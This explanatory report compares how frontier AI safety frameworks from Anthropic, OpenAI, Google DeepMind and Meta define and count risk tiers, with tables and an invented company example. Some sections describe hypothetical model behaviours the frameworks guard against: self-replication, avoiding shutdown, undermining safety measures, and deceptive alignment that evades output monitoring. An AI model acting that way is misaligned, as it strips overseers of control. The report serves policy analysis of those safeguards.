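# How many risk tiers frontier AI safety frameworks use and why the counts changed

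## What a risk tier is and how tiers are counted

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will judge and limit the most severe risks from its most capable models. "Severe" usually means serious harm to a great many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes most of the large American developers. Developers have not agreed on a figure. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework came later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such a policy, and four more have joined them since. Twelve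 companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

The policies began as voluntary promises, but the law now partly requires them. California requires advanced developers to publish a framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists what signatories commit to, including having such a framework and deciding whether each model's risks are acceptable.

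### If-then commitments

Frameworks are built on if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer holds back release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if", or tripwire, is that the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance, something like more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

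The "then" has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. It must also store the model so that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Secure storage matters because anyone who holds the weights can train the model's refusals away. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development earlier, once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

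It is hard to find out whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices the model, some money and some months, and see whether they produced the weapon, but nobody can run it. Developers can set people laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests are much easier to run, such as chemistry and biology questions that a competent adviser would have to get right. A model that does badly on these is probably a long way from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close to it.

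For this reason a commitment can include a buffer, so that the duty begins when test results suggest the tripwire is near, before there is proof that the model has crossed it. In 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI.

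Karnofsky acknowledges that the approach suits dangers a developer can prevent in advance, and does much less for harms that build up from many small incidents. Karnofsky also doubts that voluntary commitments will stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and wants regulation to take over in the long run.

### Domains, safeguard levels and the risk that remains

A framework assesses each area of risk, or domain, separately. The Frontier Model Forum finds rough agreement on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattack; and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes the automation of AI research. This separation makes sense because a model can be very good at finding software flaws but of little help with laboratory work. A model therefore has no single tier unless the framework has a rule for combining domains, such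 as taking the most severe tier.

Within a domain, the developer describes one or more capability thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer applies a set of protections, often grouped into safeguard levels graded by strength. A safeguard level can cover deployment (filters, monitoring, checks on who the users are), security (protection against theft of the weights), or both. The number of safeguard levels can differ from the number of thresholds, because three thresholds in three domains may all call for the same level.

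A developer can also judge risk before or after mitigation. Pre-mitigation risk is what the model could do with no safeguards, and post-mitigation risk is what remains once they are in place. Frameworks commonly include both a capability test before safeguards are added and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. A model's tier can depend heavily on which of the two is used to assign it. For example, a developer might add filters that reliably stop a model from guiding a novice to a weapon. If tiers follow pre-mitigation capability, the model stays in the high tier, which requires the filters. If tiers follow post-mitigation risk, the filters move the model down a tier. Two companies with the same tiers and identical models could therefore report different levels.

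A model's tier can also depend on what the developer compares it with. The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches. With a fixed baseline, the developer compares the help a model gives with the help available from the tools of a set year, such as 2023. With a marginal baseline, the developer compares it with whatever is available now, including other companies' models. A fixed baseline is easier to check, but a developer that keeps using one may fall behind less careful rivals. A marginal baseline can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which total risk rises even though no model reaches the threshold, because each adds only a little to the risk from what is already available.

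### RAND's five security levels

Many discussions of weight theft use the five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. The report defines each level by the attacker it could probably withstand.

| Level | What the system can probably withstand | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | none specified |
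| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | none specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the handful of most capable states | eight |

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to armed break-in. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each was for each of five classes of attacker. It generally placed a defence against a given attack in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out that attack. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security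 agencies. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies the same approach to the research know-how behind models, and proposes five cumulative levels for protecting it.

The safety frameworks, rather than the scale, determine which models need which level. The RAND team also warns that its classes of attacker are points along a continuum. The same is surely true of what models can do, so any set of tiers divides a continuum at points that somebody chose.

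### How to count

People use "threshold", "tier" and "level" loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* defines thresholds and tiers together as limits that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk and trigger particular actions. Counting tiers requires distinguishing thresholds from bands, which are the ranges of capability below, between and above the thresholds. In one domain, *n* thresholds create *n* + 1 bands, so two thresholds create three bands. A company that advertises two thresholds may therefore have the same structure as one that advertises three levels, except that the second company also names the bottom band.

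A framework's tiers can be counted in three ways. The first is to count named levels, meaning every level the framework names or numbers, whether or not anything follows from reaching it. The second is to count operative levels, meaning those at which the developer's obligations differ from the obligations one level down. The lowest level has no level below it and so is not operative, which means a domain with *n* thresholds has at most *n* operative levels. The third is to count the thresholds across all domains.

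Northlight, an invented company, assesses its models in three domains: biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. It sets two thresholds in each domain, which create three bands called green, amber and red. For a green model, Northlight must run tests and publish the results. For an amber model, it must also protect the weights to SL3 and monitor users for misuse. For a red model, it must reach SL4 and get an outside review before any release. Northlight has never decided what amber should require for cyberattack, so it treats an amber model in that domain the same as a green one.

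Northlight has six thresholds, three bands per domain and three named levels. It has two operative levels in biology, two in AI research and one in cyberattack. Each row below makes one change to this starting point.

| Change | Named levels | Thresholds | Operative levels by domain | Do duties change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | biology 2, cyber 1, research 2 | – |
| Northlight drops the name "green" | 2 | 6 | biology 2, cyber 1, research 2 | No |
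| It deletes the lower cyber threshold | 3 | 5 | biology 2, cyber 1, research 2 | No |
| It adds persuasion as a domain, with two thresholds and the usual duties | 3 | 8 | biology 2, cyber 1, research 2, persuasion 2 | Yes, more |
| It cuts amber duties in biology to match green | 3 | 6 | biology 1, cyber 1, research 2 | Yes, fewer |

The headline number of levels falls only when Northlight drops a name, which nobody inside the company would notice. The cut in biology would matter a good deal, but it changes neither the headline number nor the total number of thresholds.

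Even the operative count misses some changes. Northlight could redefine amber so that only a far more capable model reaches it, or lower the red security duty from SL4 to SL3 while keeping the outside review, and every number in the table would stay the same. Buffers can also add duties without adding a named level. If Northlight had to run a fresh round of tests whenever a model came near amber, its duties would rise at a point that isn't a listed threshold. A level whose duties the developer promises to write later counts only as a named level until the developer writes them.

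### Why have many levels, or few

The usual argument for more levels is that safeguards can then increase in proportion to risk. With a single threshold, a developer must set it either low, which requires heavy safeguards on fairly harmless models, or high, which requires none until the danger is close. The Frontier Model Forum makes a version of this argument, saying that clear triggers avoid both premature investment in safeguards and late protection. According to the RAND report, meeting its highest level would mean rethinking how companies build data centres, and some of the work could take years, so a lower level can mark when a company should start.

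AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* supports the code's requirement that companies define tiers in advance, because they must then decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before they have a finished model they want to sell. This is a good reason to write the upper tiers early, but a weaker reason to have many of them.

But each extra line needs its own description, a test that can detect it and duties that differ from those of adjacent lines. The tests are the weak point, because if they can show only that a model is well below a line, they often can't show whether a model has crossed either of two lines set close together. The company, its critics and perhaps a regulator will then argue about where the model belongs. Fewer lines mean fewer such arguments, and staff can more easily remember what each line requires them to do.

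The RAND interviews show a similar pattern for safeguards, with much less expert agreement on the higher security levels than on the lower ones. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and differed over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed on fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

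The case for early warning also depends on the lower level requiring action. Northlight's amber band for cyberattack gives a warning but requires no one to act. A buffer below a single threshold can serve much of the same purpose without another named tier, though outsiders will find it harder to see whether a company has acted on it.

Neither the EU code nor California's statute sets the number of tiers. In the passage METR quotes, the EU code requires risk tiers that are measurable, are based on model capabilities, and include at least one tier the model has not yet reached, so a signatory whose model reaches its top tier has to define another. Under California's statute, a developer's thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds".

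## 2023: Anthropic's numbered safety levels and OpenAI's four-level scorecard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Anthropic placed each model on a single numbered scale, while OpenAI graded each model separately in four areas of risk.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophic risks, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous biological materials.

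A biosafety level is a set of laboratory precautions, which are stricter for more dangerous pathogens. Anthropic likewise meant a label such as "ASL-3" to refer mainly to a set of safety measures, but it also used the label for any model whose abilities call for those measures. Anthropic removed this double meaning a year later.

Each level had containment measures, which set conditions for training and storing a model, and deployment measures, which set conditions for using it. From ASL-3 upwards, the deployment measures also covered use by Anthropic's own staff. Each level added to the measures of the one below.

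| Level | What put a model there | To train and store it | To deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a 2018 language model | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but no real increase in risk | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Current good practice, such as a usage policy and training the model to refuse harmful requests |
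| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of an ability to replicate itself | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; a definition of ASL-4 | Attempts by leading experts to draw out catastrophic help, which must fail; automated detection of misuse; rapid fixes |
| ASL-4 | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |
| ASL-5+ | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

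Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its leading model, at ASL-2, and thought other companies' best models probably belonged there too. A model at this level might give information about weapons that a search engine could also provide, or rarer information too unreliable to be of much use. The ASL-2 deployment measures overlapped heavily with promises Anthropic had made to the White House in July 2023, and for its products at the time, the policy mostly put existing practice in writing.

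One of two ways a model could reach ASL-3 was by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with resources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic left other companies' language models out of this comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom". The baseline could still change for other reasons. For example, if defences against biological attack improved, an ASL-3 model might later drop back to ASL-2.

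The other way was to show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. They included writing a simple worm that spreads to poorly protected computers and secretly altering another language model so that it insults anyone who asks for its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold by passing at least half the tasks. Anthropic described the five as placeholders and expected to replace them.

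For both routes, Anthropic counted any ability that someone could bring out with further work costing less than 1 percent of the original training. A thief could remove refusal training for less than that, so it was largely irrelevant to a model's level, and an ASL is therefore a rating of the model before mitigations.

### The buffer and the pause

Since a model might cross the threshold partway through training, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements made after training. It aimed to have the tests trigger a sixfold increase in effective compute before the threshold, so that a model could not go from below the trigger point to the threshold between two tests.

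If a test triggered before the ASL-3 containment measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test was too cautious, it would write a new one and update the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

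The buffer proved hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy, where it acknowledged in October 2024 that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, the most exact part of the buffer. Anthropic could not yet predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, which is plausible for models well short of ASL-3.

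### Why ASL-4 was left open

Anthropic explained the blank rows by pointing to a limit of the biosafety analogy. The highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, which people can study to decide what precautions they need, whereas the higher ASLs cover systems that nobody has built. Anthropic called this "building the airplane while flying it", and thought that any attempt to define every level in 2023 would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". It expected experience with ASL-2 and ASL-3 to change its views. *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) also gave the simpler reason that ASL-4 was "too far from present systems".

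Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined, but promised to define each one before it first trained a model at the level below. It later dropped this promise. In the policy, Anthropic committed only to describing ASL-4 abilities and the tests for their warning signs, but it said in the announcement that it would also write the ASL-4 safety measures before reaching ASL-3. The broader commitment is much more demanding, because a company can describe a dangerous ability without knowing how to contain it.

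Anthropic guessed at what ASL-4 might look like. AI might have become the main source of national security risk in some area, such as cyberattack, rather than only a significant contributor, as at ASL-3. A model might be able to replicate itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Its weights might massively boost a malicious AI programme. Security would have to make theft prohibitively costly for a state, even if it had help from a significant number of employees and the model itself. Anthropic would also need positive evidence that the model would not try to undermine the company's safety measures. Anthropic expected all this to "bear little resemblance to the final version", and said there would probably be levels above ASL-4.

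The promise was a reasonable compromise between inventing rules for systems that didn't exist yet and having no rules at all. But Anthropic would be writing the ASL-4 rules just as it was preparing to train an ASL-3 model, when it had the strongest commercial reasons to set the next threshold high. There was some protection against this, all of it internal: changes to the policy needed approval from Anthropic's board, after consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that takes part in the company's governance.

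### OpenAI's scorecard

Axios, in *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), described OpenAI's 27-page framework as "a matrix approach". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has four categories:

- cybersecurity;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or get them to act;
- model autonomy, which includes self-replication and AI research.

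OpenAI planned to score each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category, both before and after mitigation, and to record the scores on a scorecard. The sample scorecard also had a row for "unknown unknowns", for which OpenAI had not yet defined any levels.

In the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for example, a model rated Low gives information of "comparable utility to existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines. A model rated Medium gives experts "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known threat. OpenAI considered this a limited risk because such experts already have most of what they need.

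At High, the help extends to "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as someone who has taken an introductory university biology course. A model also scores High if it enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat. A model scores Critical if it enables anyone to create a known threat, enables an expert to create a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" comparable to the worst known biological agents, or can run the whole process of making a threat through connected laboratory equipment without human intervention.

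The levels rise as less skilled people can get useful help and as the weapon becomes more dangerous, but neither skill nor danger has natural breaks. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz thought that High and Critical were often very close together. Mowshowitz guessed that a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of an introductory science course in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook, which leaves little difference between a student and "anyone". In cybersecurity, either of two abilities counts as High, and a model with both would be almost at Critical. If Mowshowitz was right, OpenAI would have little time to prepare for Critical once a model reached High.

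Mowshowitz also thought the Critical thresholds were too high, and asked what a fifth level would look like, at which a company should delete the weights as quickly as possible. Some of the Critical definitions might already describe such a level. Mowshowitz would have preferred continuous scores, such as 2.6 for persuasion, to four labels. A continuous score would show how close a model was to the next threshold, but OpenAI would still have had to choose the score at which its duties began.

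OpenAI said it used gradations of risk because monitoring them would let it "get in front of escalating threats" and apply more tailored mitigations. It also said it needed early warning because the safeguards for High and Critical models, such as stronger security, take a long time to build. It called its estimates of where the levels should fall speculative.

### What each score required

OpenAI's framework had three rules, which it called safety baselines. Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, described them as thresholds that trigger changes to security, development and deployment in a statement on US senator Chuck Schumer's website.

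| Score in any category | If the score is before mitigation | If the score is after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No added duty | OpenAI may deploy the model and develop it further |
| Medium | No added duty | OpenAI may deploy the model and develop it further |
| High | Harden security to prevent theft of the model | OpenAI may develop the model further but may not deploy it |
| Critical | As for High, plus dependable evidence that the model will not start critical-risk tasks unless told to | OpenAI may not deploy the model or develop it further, except to make it safer |

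The duties for each level applied by the time a model reached it, and OpenAI would begin work on them when it forecast that a model would reach it. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, a newly trained model scores High for persuasion. OpenAI tightens security against the people most likely to want it, probably including foreign disinformation groups, and releases the model only after mitigations lower its score to Medium. OpenAI counted restricting access to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, so a model too dangerous for the public might still be deployable to a small group.

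Mowshowitz objected strongly to the rule for Critical. It let OpenAI continue training a model that scored Critical before mitigation, as long as mitigations brought the score down to High. A model that can break out of its developer's systems is dangerous while it is still in training, and Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should stop before further training could take a model to Critical. Anthropic's buffer was meant to do this for its own levels. OpenAI promised to test more often, at every doubling of effective compute, but set no margin below its thresholds.

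OpenAI's framework imposed no new requirements when a model went from Low to Medium. OpenAI wrote that its procedural commitments are triggered "when any of the tracked risk categories increase in severity", but none of them began at Medium. The tests, monthly internal reports and safety drills applied whatever a model scored. A rise to Medium would change the scorecard, and OpenAI's leadership could decide to do more, but the framework did not require it. Medium mattered only as the highest score at which a model could be deployed, which is the same as barring deployment from High upward.

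OpenAI published its first scores in August 2024. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated the model Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. The Medium score was marginal, since material from the model was no more persuasive overall than professional human writing but did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI took the highest category score as the overall score, so GPT-4o was Medium overall. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-4o system card*, called the High thresholds "alarmingly high" and complained that the Medium ones "don't matter at all".

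The Medium label affected what OpenAI chose to do, even though OpenAI could have ignored it without breaking any commitment. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) rated its reasoning model o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical and biological threats. It reported that it had strengthened its safeguards partly because of those ratings, and had increased its monitoring in both areas. Medium therefore worked as an early warning, much as OpenAI had intended.

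A later model, o3-mini, was also Medium in model autonomy, according to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*. OpenAI wrote in its revised *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. So while the Beta was in force, these models crossed only the threshold for Medium, which triggered no required action. The revision dropped Low and Medium and left what OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) called "two clear thresholds".

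Mowshowitz objected instead that Medium covered too wide a range. Mowshowitz mostly agreed that OpenAI could release a model that had only just reached Medium, but not that it could release any model that scored below High in its internal tests. The framework treated both cases alike. A threshold within Medium with its own requirements would have separated them, so four levels may have been too few for this purpose, even though one of them imposed no requirements.

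### One ladder and four scores

The counting rules give the following results.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Named levels | 5, of which 3 have definitions | 4 |
| Separate scales | 1 | 4 |
| Thresholds with definitions | 2, with two routes to the upper one | 12, three in each category |
| Operative levels | 2 (ASL-2 and ASL-3) | 2 in each category (High and Critical) |

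Both companies had two operative levels on each scale, but the match is partly a coincidence. Anthropic's models were already at ASL-2, so ASL-3 was the only defined level that could still change what the company had to do. OpenAI had two such levels ahead of it, High and Critical. High roughly matches ASL-3, since both required better security and effective safeguards before release. Critical had no counterpart in Anthropic's policy because Anthropic had not defined ASL-4.

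OpenAI described one more level than Anthropic, but in less detail. Anthropic named the attackers that its ASL-3 security should withstand, and promised to keep records of ASL-3 models' inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. OpenAI let its security team decide what counted as adequate protection, and listed measures that this "might require". Mowshowitz thought "might" was the wrong word for models this dangerous.

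The two systems would treat a model that is excellent at biology and mediocre at everything else differently. Anthropic would classify it as ASL-3 and apply all the ASL-3 measures, including having experts try to get help from it with cyberattacks as well as weapons. OpenAI would score it High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and Low in the other categories, and would direct its mitigations at the weapons risk. OpenAI said it kept the categories separate partly because targeted measures reduce the need for "broader, more disruptive actions". It also expected abilities in different domains to improve at different speeds, and wanted specialists to design the tests for each domain.

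For release decisions, however, OpenAI's four scores worked much like a single scale, because one post-mitigation score of High was enough to block deployment. The separate scores mattered more for choosing safeguards and for telling outsiders which risks were high. They also covered more risks than Anthropic's levels. Anthropic left misinformation to its other safety work, so an extraordinarily persuasive model would not have reached ASL-3 for that reason alone, whereas OpenAI could have rated it High or Critical.

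If filters made the biology model safe enough to release, Anthropic would still call it ASL-3, while OpenAI's scorecard would show High before mitigation and Medium after. Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment measures also applied to internal use by its own staff. OpenAI defined deployment as release for external impact, so its researchers might still use a model daily that the company could not release.

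## May 2024 to February 2025: Google DeepMind's thresholds by domain and Meta's three outcome thresholds

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, becoming the third of the leading AI companies to adopt such a policy, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Meta followed in February 2025, days before an AI summit in Paris. Google DeepMind set separate thresholds for each domain and gave the model as a whole no label. Meta sorted whole models into three levels according to how much a model would help someone carry out one of a short list of catastrophes. Neither company used a numbered ladder like Anthropic's. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower level and Meta rewrote its framework.

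### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes them as levels at which, "absent mitigation measures, models may pose heightened risk". To set a CCL, staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a domain, then the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Version 1.0 also counts any ability that foreseeable fine-tuning or extra software could bring out.

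Version 1.0 had seven CCLs in four domains. Version 2.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), also had seven, but not the same seven.

| Domain | Version 1.0, May 2024 | Version 2.0, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy 1: acquires resources and uses them to run copies of itself on rented hardware | Dropped |
| Biology, later all of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Bio amateur enablement 1: significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats | CBRN uplift 1: significantly assists a low-resourced actor, who becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties |
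| | Bio expert enablement 1: significantly enables an expert to develop new biological threats | Dropped |
| Cyber | Cyber autonomy 1: fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations | Cyber autonomy 1: drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| | Cyber enablement 1: enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | Cyber uplift 1: cuts the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less |
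| AI research (machine learning R&D) | Level 1: significantly accelerates research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Uplift 1: substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate |
| | Level 2: fully automates AI research at a fraction of human labour costs | Autonomy 1: fully automates AI research at a competitive cost |
| Deceptive alignment | None | Instrumental reasoning 1: the model is aware and stealthy enough that, without added safeguards, it might significantly undermine human control |
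| | None | Instrumental reasoning 2: the same, even when someone monitors the model's outputs |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

Google DeepMind explained in a footnote why it dropped the autonomy threshold. It said the new section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control, covered most of the danger. Its analysis also suggested that guarding against people misusing an autonomous model would require no special deployment safeguards, and that the second of RAND's five security levels (SL2) would be enough.

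Version 2.0 expanded the biology domain to include chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which Google DeepMind had named as candidates in 2024, but it dropped the expert threshold. Neither version 2.0 nor the announcement, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), explains why. In 2024 Google DeepMind had justified that threshold on the grounds that a very small number of biological agents could do exceptional harm, and that new ones might be as bad. The new threshold refers only to a "low-resourced actor", so a model that helped a well-funded team of biologists design a new pathogen might not reach it. By contrast, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) names Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies whose thresholds cover help to people with doctoral-level training.

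The threshold for accelerating AI research also changed, from three times the pace of algorithmic progress to twice the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. It is hard to say whether the new threshold is lower, because the two measure different things. The threshold for full automation fell, since a model no longer had to do the work at a fraction of the human cost and only had to be competitive with researchers who use AI tools.

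Most of the names end in "1", which leaves room for higher levels, and Google DeepMind expected in 2024 to add some. The two cyber CCLs are each the first level of a separate track, so a model could reach either one first. Two thresholds create three bands only when they come in order, as the two for AI research do.

### Separate grades for safeguards

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind graded its safeguards on two scales that had nothing to do with the domains. Security ran from level 0, ordinary industry practice, to level 4, at which the weights would generally be out of reach of any human. Deployment safeguards ran from 0 to 3:

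- Level 0 was the usual safety training and filters.
- Level 1 added the industry's full set of safeguards against the particular dangerous capability, with occasional tests by people trying to get round them.
- Level 2 required Google DeepMind to set a target for how robust the safeguards should be, and to show that they met it before release.
- Level 3 meant high confidence that nobody could get at the capability at all. Google DeepMind said that how to do this was still an open research problem.

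With two scales, a company can match protection to the danger. The main danger with a model that could speed up AI research is theft, so it needs strong security, while a model that gives novices dangerous advice about biology mainly needs filters. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) gave another reason for grading protections, that strong measures can slow innovation and reduce access.

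But version 1.0 didn't assign any level to any CCL, though Google DeepMind promised to do so later. Until then, when a model came near a CCL, the company had to write a response plan and apply unspecified "appropriate" mitigations. The duties were the same at both AI research levels, so this report counts them as two named levels but at most one operative level. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary written at the time, was forgiving about such gaps, arguing that any framework, even "a highly incomplete and unambitious one", is far better than none.

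Version 2.0 supplied the pairing for security, using RAND's scale in place of Google DeepMind's own.

| CCL in version 2.0 | Recommended safeguard | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | SL2 | A leak could do great damage, but low-resourced actors are unlikely to pose much threat of theft |
| Cyber autonomy 1 and cyber uplift 1 | SL2 | Theft could allow more attacks, but defences may improve too, so the net cost of theft is unclear |
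| AI research uplift 1 | SL3 | A thief could use the model to develop more powerful ones |
| AI research autonomy 1 | SL4, which the whole field would have to adopt | A thief with enough computing power could quickly get far beyond the other CCLs |
| Instrumental reasoning 1 | Automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Monitoring should catch a model at this level |
| Instrumental reasoning 2 | None yet | Google DeepMind was still researching what would work |

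The reasoning on weapons has a gap, because even if a low-resourced actor cannot break into Google, a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them, and the low-resourced actor could then download them. For a model with roughly similar abilities, Anthropic's ASL-3 required security against non-state attackers in general, which is more than SL2 provides. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind's first level above ordinary practice had been approximately RAND's SL3, so SL2 was a new, lower level.

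For deployment, Google DeepMind replaced the four levels with a single process, based on the old level 2, for every misuse CCL. Developers build safeguards and write a safety case, an assessable argument that the severe risks are now acceptably small. A governance body must approve the safety case before the model's general release, and staff update it afterwards. Google DeepMind reasoned that all critical capabilities warrant this much care, and that the same process extends to cases where nobody should have access.

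Version 2.0 therefore has one operative level in weapons, one in cyber (two parallel thresholds with the same duties), two in AI research and one in deceptive alignment. Both versions have seven CCLs, but version 1.0 was much less definite and specified hardly any duties.

Some commitments also became looser. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, but in 2025 it intended only to test them "regularly". The 2024 version said that if safeguards were not ready, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols, so that no model reached a CCL unprotected. Under the 2025 version, the response plan "may involve" a hold. Google DeepMind also warned in 2025 that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar, because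 protecting one company's weights does little good if another company leaks an equally capable model. This reasoning holds for security but is weaker for the safety cases, which protect the public from Google's own products.

### From alert to release in the cyber domain

Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind gives a new model the sort of tools and software that outsiders would probably attach to it, then runs what it calls early warning evaluations. Each evaluation has an alert threshold set below the CCL. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the CCL before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may lower the alert threshold or test more often.

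The model sets off the alerts for both cyber CCLs. Company experts, and outside experts if needed, then judge how close it actually is to the CCLs. If it is still far away, the response may be only more tests. If it is close, staff write a response plan, and one or more governance bodies, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, review and approve it.

The plan sets the same security level for both CCLs, SL2 or higher. The safety cases differ because the attackers differ. Cyber autonomy 1 concerns many unskilled attackers running cheap attacks on small, poorly defended organisations. Cyber uplift 1 concerns a fairly well-resourced group attacking a government body or a power grid for a tenth of what the attack would have cost with 2024 AI tools. Filters that deter the unskilled attackers might delay the better-resourced group by only a week. The governance body must find the case adequate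 for each CCL the model has reached, so a model that has reached both but has an adequate case for only one is held back.

This rule covers only "general availability", which Google DeepMind defines as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. Google DeepMind could run a trial with selected customers before the governance body approved the safety case. If Google DeepMind thought the model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it would "aim" to inform the appropriate government authorities.

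### How Meta works back from catastrophe

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) instead starts with the catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent and maps the ways people might bring them about. It then sets out threat scenarios, which describe how a particular kind of attacker would use a model toward one of these outcomes. For each scenario, it identifies enabling capabilities, the abilities a model would need for the scenario to work.

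Meta lists an outcome only if it meets four criteria. Meta must be able to trace a plausible path to the outcome and simulate part of that path. The outcome must be catastrophic in scale. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody can currently achieve it at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Six outcomes in two domains met the criteria, with eight threat scenarios in total.

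| Outcome | What the threat scenarios describe |
|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best security practice | A complete attack, such as stealing a company's most valuable secrets, for much less than the black-market price or in a short time |
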